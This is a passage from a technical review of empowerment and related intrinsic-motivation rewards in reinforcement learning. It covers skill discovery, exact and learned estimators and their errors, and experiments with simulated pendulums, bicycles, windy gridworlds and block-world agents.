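Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN), give a similar reward, ln q(z | s) − ln p(z), in every state the agent visits. DIAYN keeps all skills equally likely. In their experiments, the earlier method learned p(z) and soon practised only a handful of skills, because it chose the more diverse ones more often and so trained them more. DIAYN also rewards the agent for acting as randomly as it can while each skill remains recognisable, which makes the skills more distinct. Simulated robots trained this way learned to run, hop and flip without any task reward.

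DADS, from Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, works in the other direction and predicts the outcome from the skill:

r = ln [ q(s′ | s, z) / average over other skills zᵢ of q(s′ | s, zᵢ) ]

A skill earns reward when its transitions are easy to predict from the skill and unlike those of other skills. The learned q is a skill-level world model that a planner can use to choose a sequence of skills once it is given a task.

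None of these methods rewards the noisy room, because a random landing place doesn't help identify the skill, but all of them can reward using the switches. Thirty lamp settings are enough to identify 30 skills perfectly, so an agent at the panel could get the maximum reward of 3.40 nats without learning to walk.

Eysenbach and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles the door case. Their agent started in a narrow hallway that opened into a large room. Its skills overlapped in the hallway, where they were hard to tell apart, and separated in the room. The agent passed up early reward because the room offered more later.

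Skill discovery from a fixed start differs from empowerment maximisation because it gives the agent no reason to look for a better starting point. Suppose an agent always starts in the far corner of the three-by-three room and each skill lasts two steps. It can reach six cells, so the best possible set of skills scores ln 6 ≈ 1.79 nats. An agent that maximises two-step empowerment would walk to the door, where it can reach 11 cells, or on into the large room, where it can reach 13.

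Skill discovery can also miss states that the agent could reach from its starting state. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) shows that with N skills, the agent can earn a reward of up to ln N in a familiar state but earns zero in a state it has never visited, because q assigns every skill equal probability there. The agent therefore has little incentive to look for new states. In the paper's maze experiment, existing methods only divided up the states that a random policy already visited.

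An agent can use skills to estimate empowerment, as in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (2024). *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) proposed that agents should seek out regions where many skills apply. To do this, an agent needs empowerment estimates for many starting states and another policy to move between those states.

### Options that are worth something

The rewards so far give a useless lamp setting the same weight as a useful location. To treat them differently, someone has to say what the options are for. One way is to average the value that the agent could attain over a set of goals:

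A(s) = Σ over goals g of p(g) · V*_g(s)

where V*_g(s) is the value of state s under the best policy for goal g. POWER is a normalised average of this kind over many possible reward functions, and the same sort of average with a minus sign can penalise an agent for gaining options.

Suppose the agent's goal is to be on a particular cell of a three-by-three block after one step, with all nine cells equally likely to be the goal. From the centre of the block on ordinary floor, the agent can reach five of the cells with certainty, so its average success probability is 0.56. In the noisy room it reaches each cell with probability one in nine, so the average is 0.11. The switches add nothing if every goal is a location. But if each of the 1,024 lamp settings is a goal, an agent at the panel can attain any of them, while an agent elsewhere can attain only the current one. An average over every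 distinguishable state would therefore reward useless control, as empowerment does, and avoiding this depends on which goals are chosen.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the two kinds of measure can favor opposite choices. A person stands in a hub with a board of switches and doors to different rooms. A machine assistant can make either the switches or the doors work. With ten switches, ten rooms and ten steps, the person's empowerment over whole paths is 10 ln 11 ≈ 24.0 nats if the switches work and ln 101 ≈ 4.6 nats if the doors do. But the person's goals are to enter the rooms, which is impossible if only the switches work.

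Economists have a more specific concept. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced quasi-option value in 1974, in a paper on whether to develop or preserve natural areas. It is the gain from delaying an irreversible choice until more is known:

QOV = E[ max over a of U(a, θ) ] − max over a of E[ U(a, θ) ]

where U is the payoff of choice a and θ is the fact still unknown. Say that the small room pays 6, the large room pays 20 or nothing with equal probability, and the agent will soon learn which. If it must decide now, it goes through the door for an expected payoff of 10. If it waits, it goes through only after good news, for an expected payoff of (20 + 6)/2 = 13. The quasi-option value is 3, and waiting makes sense if the delay costs less than that.

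An agent with a long-horizon empowerment reward also waits at the door, but it waits forever. Quasi-option value gives a reason to wait only while news is still to come. Quasi-option value is also zero for the noise and the switches, unless watching the noise reveals something about θ or a lamp setting might turn out to have a payoff. But to use it, the designer has to specify the payoffs and what the agent expects to learn.

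| Reward | Counts noise as options? | Counts useless switches? | One-way door to a larger room | Needs stated goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | No | Yes | Stays if the horizon is long | No |
| Number of reachable states | Yes | Yes | Stays if the horizon is long | No |
| Entropy of the final state | Yes | Yes | Depends on the policy | No |
| Path entropy, maximum occupancy | Yes, unless β = 0 | Yes | Goes through | No |
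| Skill discovery | No | Yes | Some skills go through | No |
| Average attainable value | No | Only if settings are goals | Depends on the goals | Yes |
| Quasi-option value | No | Only if a setting may pay | Waits for news, then decides | Yes, as payoffs |

### How curiosity differs

Empowerment also differs from curiosity in the test cases, because curiosity's reward usually fades as the agent learns. A curious agent at the panel has nothing left to learn after flipping each switch a few times, but its empowerment there is still 6.93 nats on the thousandth visit. The exception is a reward for surprise, −ln p(s′ | s, a) under the agent's model, which stays at 2.20 nats per step in the noisy room.

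The door shows most clearly how curiosity differs from a reward for options. After a hundred visits to every cell of the small room, the visit-count bonus there has dropped to 0.1, while any cell behind the door would earn a bonus of 1. The curious agent therefore goes through, and it would do so even if the door led only to a broom cupboard. An agent rewarded for options can't score the move without some idea of what is behind the door.

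Learning affects option-value rewards when the agent has to estimate them. Gregor and colleagues point out that an option is useless to an agent that can't learn to carry it out. As the agent acquires skills, its estimate of its empowerment tends to rise, whereas a curiosity reward tends to fall. They conclude that the agent should head for the states where it expects to have the most control after learning, which may not be the states where it has the most control now.

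Some evidence suggests that people, too, give more weight to usable knowledge than to knowledge as such. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, gave 70 participants an alchemy game in which they had to discover how flasks influenced one another. At each step, participants chose a coarse, medium or fine view of the flasks. Fine views distinguished more values but were noisier. Participants chose the medium view 43 per cent of the time, and those who used it more achieved somewhat more of their goals (a correlation of 0.24).

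The researchers then compared several explanations for these choices. A variant of empowerment best predicted the level of detail. It treats edits to the agent's own model as the actions and, in this test, counts two models as different only if they achieve different goals. Ordinary empowerment best predicted which flask a participant would manipulate. Information gain, the standard formula for curiosity, was not the best predictor of either choice.

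## Computing empowerment from a learned model

The empowerment values given so far mostly come from small worlds with known transition probabilities, where someone can list every action sequence and outcome. A robot with a camera has no such list and must learn from experience what its actions do. Researchers have therefore replaced the exact calculation with estimates from data, and errors in these estimates affect how the agent acts.

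### The exact calculation

The standard way to find a channel's capacity is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability and then alternates between two steps. The first step scores each sequence a by how much its outcomes differ from the average outcome:

d(a) = Σ over s′ of p(s′ | s, a) · ln [ p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s) ]

Here p(s′ | s) is the chance of reaching s′, averaged over all sequences and weighted by their current probabilities. The second step multiplies each sequence's probability by e^d(a) and rescales the results to add up to 1. This shifts probability from redundant sequences to those with distinctive outcomes. The average score, weighted by the probabilities before this update, is the current mutual information.

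State 1 of the three-state example illustrates one update. Action A leads to states 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and D leads to states 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If both actions are equally likely, states 1, 2 and 3 have average probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. A's score is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) = 0.473, and D's score is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.10) = 0.599.

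| | A | D |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the update | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Score d | 0.473 | 0.599 |
| Probability × e^d | 0.803 | 0.910 |
| Probability after rescaling | 0.469 | 0.531 |

The update raises the mutual information from 0.536 to 0.538 nats, close to the maximum of 0.539. The highest score is always an upper limit on the capacity, so it limits how much further the mutual information can rise. The capacity had to lie between 0.536 and 0.599 before the update, and between 0.538 and 0.549 afterwards. In the example with 100 actions, 99 of them redundant, a single update raises the probability of the remaining action from 0.01 to 0.5, which is the exact solution.

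Empowerment is hard to compute because there are so many action sequences. Five actions over five steps give 3,125. In a continuous world, the algorithm compares the outcomes of each sequence with those of every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of sequences, here to nearly ten million per update. A sixth step multiplies this by 25. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) also notes that exact empowerment has to be solved separately in every state, whereas Bellman's equation computes the value of a state from the values of its neighbours.

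### A learned model with error bars

Jung and colleagues extended the calculation to continuous environments with unknown dynamics. Their agent learns its world model by Gaussian process regression, which fits a smooth function to data and gives each prediction as a bell curve with a mean and a variance. They train a separate model for each combination of action and state coordinate, so a pendulum described by its angle and speed, with three possible pushes, needs six models.

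To estimate empowerment, the agent predicts a normal distribution of outcomes for each action sequence. It draws random samples from each distribution and averages the logarithm in the score over them (Monte Carlo integration). It then runs the Blahut-Arimoto updates as before. As the agent acts, it adds observed transitions to its data and refits the model in batches.

Predicting several steps ahead requires a shortcut, in which the agent treats the mean of each prediction as the actual next state and predicts again from there. This drops the uncertainty from all but the last step, so the final bell curve tends to be too narrow. Jung and colleagues considered the error negligible for their horizons of three to five steps, but it tends to make empowerment come out too high, because outcomes look more predictable than they are.

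The method still had to list every action sequence. Researchers removed that requirement either by training a neural network to predict actions from their outcomes or by approximating the world with a simpler channel.

### Guessing the action from the outcome

Mutual information is symmetric. Instead of measuring how much the action reveals about the outcome, one can measure how much the outcome reveals about the action. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, used this to obtain a lower bound:

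I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[ ln q(a | s, s′) ]

The decoder network q takes the starting and final states and assigns a probability to each action sequence that could have connected them. The expectation averages over actions and their actual outcomes. The bound is exact if q gives the true probabilities and lower otherwise.

In cell 2 of the slippery corridor, where the agent goes the wrong way one time in ten, choosing Left and Right with equal probability gives a mutual information of 0.368 nats. If the agent arrives in cell 3, the decoder should give Right a probability of 0.9. The bound is then 0.693 + 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.368. An overconfident decoder that gives Right a probability of 0.99 yields only 0.224, because its rare mistakes incur a large logarithmic penalty.

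Guessing which action connects two states is usually easier than predicting a future state. Belikov points out that in a simple grid, only one action takes the agent from one given cell to another, while an agent in the central cell has four possible next cells. The difference is much larger with images, because a decoder that guesses the action doesn't have to generate a picture.

Mohamed and Rezende alternated between training the decoder on past interactions and adjusting the agent's distribution over action sequences so that sequences the decoder could recognise became more likely. Another network learned to predict the empowerment estimate directly from the state. They had to cap the randomness of the action distribution because its variance could otherwise grow without limit. They took outcomes from real interaction instead of learning a world model, which was hard to do accurately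 in 2015.

Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, put a world model back in. They learned it from sensor data and required it to be differentiable, which means that the agent can calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted outcome. Training then runs in imagination:

1. The policy generates a trajectory inside the model.
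2. At each state on the trajectory, a separate "source" network picks a trial action and the model predicts its result.
3. The decoder gives a probability q for that action. The difference between ln q and the log-probability that the source gave the action is a one-sample estimate of the bound.
4. The source and the decoder change so as to raise the estimate, and the policy changes so as to reach states where it is high.

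The trained policy picks an action in one pass through a network, which is fast enough for real-time control. Changing how far the policy looks ahead doesn't require retraining the decoder. Karl and colleagues state that the method depends on a high-quality model of the dynamics. Dreamer later took the same approach with ordinary rewards, training the policy in imagination so that it could act quickly.

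### Treating the world as a noisy linear channel

Salge and colleagues noted in their 2013 review that no formula was known for the capacity of continuous channels in general. There is one for a linear channel with Gaussian noise, in which the outcome is

S′ = G(s) · a + noise

The matrix G(s) contains the effect of each action in the sequence on each part of the final state. Tiomkin and colleagues compute it from known dynamics by multiplying the derivatives at successive steps, which assumes that the actions are small. A standard decomposition of the matrix then separates the agent's influence into independent directions. Each has a gain gᵢ, which is the square of a singular value of G if the noise has variance 1. (Several of the papers print the singular value itself in this place.) The capacity is

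E(s) = max of ½ Σ ln(1 + gᵢ pᵢ), with pᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ pᵢ = P

where P is the total strength, or power, available for actions and pᵢ is the share spent on direction i. Without a limit on P, an agent could send any amount of information by acting more and more forcefully.

The solution is pᵢ = L − 1/gᵢ wherever that is positive, and zero elsewhere, with L chosen so that the shares add up to P. Engineers call this water-filling because it resembles pouring water into a tank with an uneven floor, where 1/gᵢ is the floor's height in direction i and L is the water level. With gains of 4 and 1 and a total power of 1, the level is 1.125 and the shares are 0.875 and 0.125. The empowerment is ½(ln 4.5 + ln 1.125) ≈ 0.811 nats, compared with 0.752 for an equal split. With a total power of 0.5, the first direction would get all of it.

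Few systems are linear, but an agent can learn a representation in which they are nearly linear. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) took this approach, and Zhao, Lu and colleagues developed it into a method called Latent-GCE in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020). One network compresses observations into a code, another compresses action sequences, and a third outputs a matrix for each starting code. The networks are trained so that the original observations and actions can be recovered from their codes, and so that the matrix times the action code predicts the final code. Water-filling then gives the empowerment directly, with no decoder to train.

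Zhao and colleagues compared five estimators on two simulated systems. For a ball in a box, all five correctly assigned higher empowerment to the middle than to the edges. For a pendulum, only Latent-GCE and the method of Karl and colleagues produced a map resembling the reference solution. Latent-GCE's estimates also varied less across ten training runs. But the reference map came from a linear-Gaussian calculation, so the test favoured Latent-GCE, which uses the same approximation.

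The noise level in these channels is also an assumption. The 2019 paper fixes the variance at 1 in the learned code, whatever the real randomness. Suppose a floor gives the agent a random shove after every move. The agent's actions have the same average effect as on a still floor, so an estimator that learns only the average effect and assumes fixed noise gives both floors the same score. True empowerment would be lower on the floor with random shoves.

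### The estimators in use by 2026

Both approaches have successors. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) builds the Gaussian channel into receding-horizon planning. Earlier controllers calculated the matrix along the path the system would follow if the agent did nothing, then moved in the direction in which empowerment rose fastest. That required second derivatives of the dynamics, which take a lot of computation and are often unstable. The newer method needs only first derivatives, because it calculates the matrix along each candidate plan and favours plans with high empowerment.

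Results depend heavily on the planner's search method. Chung and colleagues tested four methods with the same empowerment objective on a cart with a hanging pole. After the initial swing-up period, the pole was upright between 22 and 81 per cent of the time, depending on the method. Longer horizons did not always help, and complex systems required many parallel simulations. The researchers suggest that larger systems will need estimators without the linear-Gaussian assumption.

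Skill discovery also uses the decoder approach, but the network predicts which skill the agent was following rather than which sequence of actions it took. *Scaling Empowered Agents* estimates empowerment from such skills and compares the result with Mohamed and Rezende's method and Zhao and colleagues' Latent-GCE on simulated ants and blocks. Both older methods struggled. Latent-GCE needs data on many action sequences from the states where empowerment is high, and these data become harder to collect as the system grows. In one test, the reward depended only on the position of a ball in a walled arena. When the ant trained with Latent-GCE reached the ball, it kicked the ball into a corner, where empowerment should be low.

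### When the model overstates control

Karl and colleagues' bound is a lower bound on empowerment in the model. If the model is wrong, the bound can be higher than the agent's empowerment in the world. In the slippery corridor, true one-step empowerment in cell 2 is 0.368 nats. If the model leaves out the slipping, every imagined move succeeds, the decoder identifies every action, and the estimate is 0.693 nats. Training the decoder better wouldn't correct the estimate, because the error is in the model.

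Choosing between states makes this worse. If 100 states all have a true empowerment of 1 nat, and a model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 nats on average. An agent that goes to that state will have about half a nat less empowerment than it expects. This happens even if the errors aren't biased upwards, because the planner selects for overestimates, and a more thorough search finds more of them.

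The shortcut used by Jung and colleagues can overestimate empowerment by more as the horizon grows. Suppose each of five steps adds random noise of variance 1, and the agent's actions can spread the final position with a variance of 20. The true capacity is ½ ln(1 + 20/5) ≈ 0.80 nats. The shortcut keeps only the last step's noise and gives ½ ln(1 + 20/1) ≈ 1.52 nats, nearly twice as much.

Linear approximations produce a different error. If the matrix is computed from derivatives at the zero action, it describes only the effects of very small actions. An agent half a step from a wall can make tiny movements in every direction, so the matrix doesn't reflect the wall, and the empowerment estimate is the same as in an open field. Latent-GCE can avoid this error because it fits its matrix to action sequences of realistic size, some of which hit the wall.

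Uncertainty estimates offer some protection against model errors. Far from its data, a Gaussian process usually predicts much the same wide range of outcomes for every action, so estimated empowerment there is low and the agent has little reason to go. A neural network that outputs a single confident prediction lacks this protection. The Gaussian process's uncertainty may also keep the agent away from unfamiliar places where it would have real control.

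Mohamed and Rezende used real outcomes, so their bound does not depend on a learned model. However, a flexible decoder can still memorise which action preceded each outcome in its training data, including outcomes that were pure chance. If the lower bound is estimated on that same data, the estimate can exceed the true value. The estimate is reliable only on data the decoder was not trained on, and only for the places that data covers.

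An agent that keeps learning can correct some of these errors. If it visits a state whose empowerment its model overestimates, its actions there don't have the predicted effects, and the next update lowers the estimate. This works if the agent can survive the visit. A policy trained entirely in imagination on a fixed model retains these errors.

A language model isn't a dependable substitute for the calculation either. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a formal definition of empowerment and an environment's transition statistics, then asked it for the empowerment values, which the model systematically overestimated.

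### Information in a twitch

Even with a perfect model, an agent's computed empowerment can be high for trivial reasons. In a continuous world without noise, an agent could encode an unlimited amount of information in the decimal places of a single movement. Salge and colleagues observed that real systems always have some noise, but that a deterministic simulation has no natural noise level, so someone has to choose one.

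Under the Gaussian formula, empowerment depends heavily on this choice. For movement in one direction, the capacity is ½ ln(1 + r²), where r is the typical size of the movement divided by the typical size of the noise. Each tenfold reduction in noise adds about 2.3 nats, without limit. A robot that can vary its position along a corridor by about 3 metres, and senses it to within 30 centimetres, has an empowerment of 2.31 nats. If it can also move a fingertip by a millimetre and sense this to within a thousandth of a millimetre, the fingertip alone contributes 6.91 nats, so a robot rewarded for empowerment would give up moving along the corridor to keep the use of its finger.

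*The Geometry of Empowerment* proves that for any number of skills K and any distance ε, however small, there is a continuous world with K distinct skills whose outcomes all lie within a ball of radius ε. Empowerment grows without limit as K grows, but the benefit for later tasks can remain arbitrarily small, provided the reward changes smoothly from place to place. For example, if the reward changes by at most 1 per metre and all outcomes lie within a millimetre of a central point, the best skill earns at most 0.002 more than the worst, even though a million perfectly distinguishable skills would give an empowerment of 13.8 nats.

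The theorem shows that such worlds exist, though a designer may never meet one as extreme. *Scaling Empowered Agents* found a milder case in practice. When the reward counted all 42 variables describing the simulated ant and its ball, including every joint angle, one version of the method learned to produce small perturbations that the decoder could recognise. The estimated information was high, but the ant did nothing of interest. Because the empowerment estimate alone couldn't show whether training had worked, the researchers also measured the ant's distance from the centre of the arena and from the ball.

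The researchers tried several remedies. One was to count only chosen variables, such as the ball's position. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* makes the same choice by including a sensor matrix in the formula to select the parts of the state that count. The researchers also restricted the decoder to using only the difference between the learned features of the starting and ending states. When they replaced this with a more flexible decoder, training became less stable and behaviour got worse in every environment. Removing the decoder's separate dependence on the starting state helped with the ant but hurt performance in Crafter.

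All of these remedies, like the noise that Jung and colleagues add to their simulations, build some judgment about what matters into a reward that was supposed to need none. For example, a noise level of one centimetre is harmless for a walking robot but would hide everything a watchmaking robot does.

Assuming too little noise also magnifies errors in the world model. Suppose the model predicts that an action shifts an object by a centimetre when it actually has no effect. This error adds about 0.005 nats to the empowerment estimate if the assumed noise is 10 centimetres, but 2.31 nats, as much as the entire corridor, if the assumed noise is a millimetre.

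### What the learned representations ignore

Training on empowerment also shapes what an agent's networks represent. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) studied the decoder used in skill discovery, which predicts the skill from a summary of the starting state and a summary of the final state. They call these the forward and backward representations, respectively.

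The forward representation captures what the agent can bring about from a state. Two positions in a maze that differ only in wall colour have the same forward representation, because the same actions have the same effects in both. The backward representation captures how the agent could have reached a state. Suppose a door is open or locked at random when the agent arrives. The same behaviour leads to both situations, so they have the same backward representation, even though the agent can do much more when the door is open.

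To work out what these representations leave out, Bastankhah and colleagues divide the state into three parts:

- what the agent can control, such as its position
- what it can't control but which affects what it can do, such as a gust of wind
- what it can neither control nor use, such as static on a screen

An agent can provably always achieve maximum empowerment with skills that ignore the third part. If the skills and summaries also contain no unnecessary detail, both representations ignore it. An agent trained on empowerment therefore gets no reward for static and can stop representing it. Methods that learn to predict every observation have to model the static before they can discard it.

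The experiments took observations of a point moving in a maze, a simulated ant and a kitchen shown in images, and added noise that changed gradually over time. The learned representations varied at least about 1,000 times more with the meaningful parts of the state than with the noise. In the maze, this also held for types of noise that were absent from training, and a linear formula could almost perfectly recover the point's position from its representation. Agents that learned a task from these representations earned more reward than agents that learned from the noisy observations.

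Keeping every useful feature is harder than dropping noise. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that in some worlds the two representations together miss features that matter for control. They can guarantee that the backward representation keeps all such features under two conditions. The features, including those the agent can't influence, such as the wind, must follow deterministic rules, and any two configurations of them must be reachable from a common starting point in the same number of steps. The proofs also assume that the agent observes the full state and that the decoder is perfect. A decoder that memorises its data violates the second assumption.

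Restricting the decoder makes it less likely to reward a twitch, but may also make it miss real control. Most current skill-discovery methods, including the one in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, use the same features for the start and the end of a skill. Bastankhah and colleagues built a small world in which two states have the same future but different pasts. Forcing the decoder to treat these states alike as outcomes reduced empowerment at the starting state from 0.69 nats to zero.

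A representation trained on empowerment can leave out information that the agent can't influence but later needs. Suppose a screen displays a weather forecast that has no bearing on anything the robot can do indoors. If the representation omits the forecast, the robot can't learn from that representation alone to fetch an umbrella when rain is forecast. In theory, the representation is guaranteed to hold enough information only for tasks whose reward depends on the control-relevant parts of the state. The fingertip's position, by contrast, counts as relevant down to the last thousandth of a millimetre, because the robot fully controls it.

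## What agents do when empowerment is their only objective

Researchers have tested empowerment as a sole objective on balancing problems, in small block worlds and, since October 2026, in larger simulations that include a survival game. Most of these agents act greedily, taking the action whose next state has the highest estimated empowerment. The estimate may cover sequences of up to 15 actions, but the agent compares only states one step away. It therefore reaches a distant place with high empowerment only if empowerment rises along the way.

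### Swinging up a pole

In the simplest test, a one-metre pole with a mass of one kilogram hangs from a motor. Holding the pole level takes a torque of 9.8 newton-metres, but the motor supplies at most 5, so the agent has to swing the pole back and forth until it has enough energy to reach the top. Jung and colleagues gave an agent the exact equations of motion and a choice of five torques. With a horizon of three actions, it evaluated 125 sequences for each candidate state. The agent swung the pole up without wasting time and then kept it balanced. Jung and colleagues also computed the optimal behaviour for an agent whose explicit goal was to get the pole upright as fast as possible, and the two agents behaved almost identically.

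An agent can set a hanging pole moving at any time, but the upright position has higher empowerment because the same push has a larger effect there. Gravity amplifies a small deviation from upright but pulls a hanging pole back towards the bottom. Half a second after a push that gives the pole a speed of 0.1 radians per second, a pole that started upright has moved by 0.073 radians, but one that started hanging has moved by only 0.032. Tiomkin and colleagues show that when actions are weak, empowerment depends on how strongly later states respond to small actions. An agent that follows rising empowerment therefore moves towards the states where the system is most sensitive to control.

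Their own controller also had the equations of motion. Its motor was limited to 1 newton-metre, and it looked half a second ahead. It swung its pendulum upright in about 13 seconds and then needed only tiny torques to hold it there. With two related rewards, which measure the influence of a single action instead of a whole sequence, it took about 10 seconds. The controller also balanced a pole on a cart by pushing only the cart. These experiments test whether empowerment can guide an agent that is too weak to force the outcome, or that can act on only part of the system.

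The hardest case was a double pendulum, in which one link hangs from another and the only motor is at the joint between them, like a gymnast on a high bar who can bend only at the hips. Jung and colleagues' agent could apply full torque in either direction, which is enough to swing the links upright but too coarse to balance them. The researchers therefore added a third action, a ready-made balancing controller. That controller works only very close to the upright position, so the agent still had to get there by maximizing empowerment. Tiomkin and colleagues' agent got both links upright and balanced them without a ready-made controller.

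Staying upright is connected to empowerment in a different way in Jung and colleagues' bicycle simulation, which treats a lean of more than 12 degrees as a fall, an absorbing state with zero empowerment. The rider could shift its weight by two centimetres to either side, turn the handlebars either way, or do nothing. Jung and colleagues tried 143 starting conditions, with leans of up to 10 degrees and tilting speeds of up to 30 degrees per second. The rider kept the bicycle going for the full 20 seconds from a wide range of them. In many of the failures, no rider could have saved the bicycle, for instance because it was already leaning far to the left and tipping further. In one case, the rider fell from a starting condition whose mirror image it had survived, because of random error in the empowerment estimate. Taking more samples fixed this.

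The bicycle experiment tests whether the rider can recover from a bad start. Jung and colleagues added noise so that the empowerment calculation would give meaningful values, but they didn't test how much noise would make the rider fall.

The agents received no task, but the researchers chose the settings with one in mind. Jung and colleagues looked for the shortest horizon that produced the desired behaviour in each problem, and found suitable noise levels by trial and error. They acknowledge that empowerment would fail if the task were to hold the pole at a slant. It would also be the wrong objective for a crane operator, who wants the load to hang still. They consider empowerment particularly well suited to survival-type problems, where an agent has to keep a system within a safe region. In smooth physical systems, empowerment often rises gradually towards that region, so even an agent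 with a short horizon can find it.

### Learning to balance from experience

In a second pendulum experiment, the agent started without the equations of motion. It learned a Gaussian process model as it acted and refitted the model every 10 steps. It chose its actions by using this model to predict the next state and estimate the empowerment there. Every 500 steps, a new episode began with the pole hanging down.

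Jung and colleagues added a bonus for uncertainty because a Gaussian process tends to give unfamiliar places low empowerment. An action whose result was as uncertain as possible scored ln 125 ≈ 4.83 nats, the highest empowerment that 125 sequences can give, and less uncertain actions got smaller bonuses. Empowerment was therefore not quite the agent's only objective while it was learning, but the bonus shrank as the model improved.

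Jung and colleagues compared the agent with RMAX, a standard model-based algorithm that treats every unvisited part of the world as highly rewarding. RMAX's explicit goal was to get the pole upright quickly and keep it there. It divided the possible positions and speeds into a grid, which they made finer with each comparison.

| Agent | Episodes until its behaviour settled |
|---|---|
| Empowerment with a Gaussian process | 3 |
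| RMAX, grid size 25 | 23 |
| RMAX, grid size 50 | 60 |
| RMAX, grid size 75 | 117 |
| RMAX, grid size 100 | 165 |

The empowerment agent got the pole near the top after about 250 steps, halfway through its first episode. RMAX took more than ten times as long because it first tried each action in nearly every cell of its grid. Once trained, RMAX did somewhat better at the task, losing about 22 fewer points per episode, where each step away from the top loses one point.

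Part of the difference in learning speed comes from the models. A Gaussian process can generalise from a few samples to similar states, while RMAX's grid had to be filled cell by cell. RMAX also had to learn where the reward was, and a Gaussian process is badly suited to that. The reward is the same everywhere except in a tiny region around the top, so a smooth model that had seen only the flat part would confidently predict the same reward everywhere. An empowerment agent avoids this problem because it computes its reward from the dynamics alone, but the comparison doesn't separate this advantage from the effect of using different models. The experiment shows that the agent can still balance despite errors in a model that is still being fitted, at least in a system with only two state variables.

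### Disturbances along the way

A real cyclist also has to deal with gusts of wind. In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) studied robustness to such disturbances in gridworlds where any move can go wrong. They compared open-loop empowerment, which is based on fixed action sequences, with a closed-loop version called process empowerment.

In their first gridworld, Windy Bridge, a three-cell bridge with deadly water on both sides connects a narrow strip of land on the left to a large open area on the right. In the main comparison, wind gave each move a 30 per cent chance of taking the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Open-loop empowerment fell towards the middle of the bridge, because many fixed sequences end in the water, and rose again only on the far side. An agent following the greedy rule would therefore stay on the left. Process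 empowerment rose steadily from left to right, since an agent that notices a gust can correct its course. The two measures were identical without wind, and the gap between them grew with the noise. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani computed these values for every cell but didn't report how often an agent got across.

In two further tests an agent did move, but it also followed prescribed actions towards a goal, so empowerment was not its only objective. In a hallway with a horseshoe-shaped obstacle, the prescribed actions always pushed the agent to the right, which would get it stuck a third of the time. Mixing in actions that increased empowerment steered it around the obstacle. Open-loop and process empowerment both worked without noise, but only process empowerment still worked when 20 per cent of moves were random. The other test used a circular racetrack, where some prescribed actions pushed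 the agent off the road. With 25 per cent random moves, open-loop empowerment failed almost completely, while process empowerment still worked. The evidence consists of sample paths, so it doesn't give a success rate.

Process empowerment also has a flaw. It measures how much the final state depends on both the agent's actions and the states it passed through, which can be due to chance. In the noisy room, the agent has no control over where it lands, but knowing its cell after one step helps to predict its cell after two, so its two-step process empowerment is about 0.85 nats. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani acknowledge that their measure includes the influence of noise. They prefer it because they have an algorithm for computing it and don't yet have an equally convenient one for a version that counts only the actions.

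### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

Salge and colleagues put agents in a three-dimensional block world inspired by Minecraft, where, unlike a pendulum agent, they could change their surroundings as well as move through them. An agent could walk in four directions, pick up or place a block in any of six directions, destroy the block it was carrying, or wait. Twelve actions over 15 steps allow about 15 million billion sequences, so the agent tried 1,000 random ones in an exact simulation and counted the different locations where it ended up. The count included only the agent's own location, so a block was useful only if it helped the agent reach more places, for example as part of a staircase.

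In the first experiment, three kinds of agent spent 1,000 turns in a world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the lowest five layers. They all had the same objective but different bodies:

- An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and used the blocks to build staircases to the upper levels.
- A flying agent dug a shaft down the middle and destroyed the blocks, which were only obstacles to it.
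- An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually left the ground as it was, because it could not have got out of a hole.

The places the third agent could reach by digging down would have trapped it, but they still counted towards its empowerment, as the absorbing state did in the three-state example.

Salge and colleagues also calculated how much empowerment the other two kinds of agent would have had in the same position. While the climbing agent was building, its empowerment rose steadily until about turn 700. The flying agent's empowerment in the same world went up and down, and the construction sometimes raised it by accident. The finished world was better for the climber than for either of the others. The reward contained nothing about other agents, so any effect on them was a side effect.

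In the second experiment, a stream of lava divided the world and killed any agent that came next to it. Nearly every agent soon built a bridge. To do this, an agent had to pick up a block at a safe distance, carry it back and place it over the lava. Each step slightly increased the agent's empowerment, so the greedy rule led it to build the bridge without planning the whole sequence.

In the third experiment, lava spread from one corner of the world and would cover the surface unless something stopped it. None of the agents died in about 50 trials. Most often, an agent placed a block at the level of the lava and stood on it, sometimes doing nothing more for the rest of the trial. The second most common response was to dig a cave, seal the entrance and excavate tunnels while avoiding breaking through the ceiling. Some agents stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. All agents started from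 the same position, so the differences came from the random choice of sequences to try.

Salge and colleagues concede that an ordinary penalty for touching lava would probably also have kept the agents alive. But an agent that only avoids lava has no reason to dig tunnels or build bridges to the other side. Salge and colleagues didn't test such an agent, and all of their agents had a perfect model of a world without noise. The survival record shows that empowerment can motivate an agent to protect itself when it knows exactly what each action will do, but not how well this works with a faulty model.

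### One policy for skills and another for good positions

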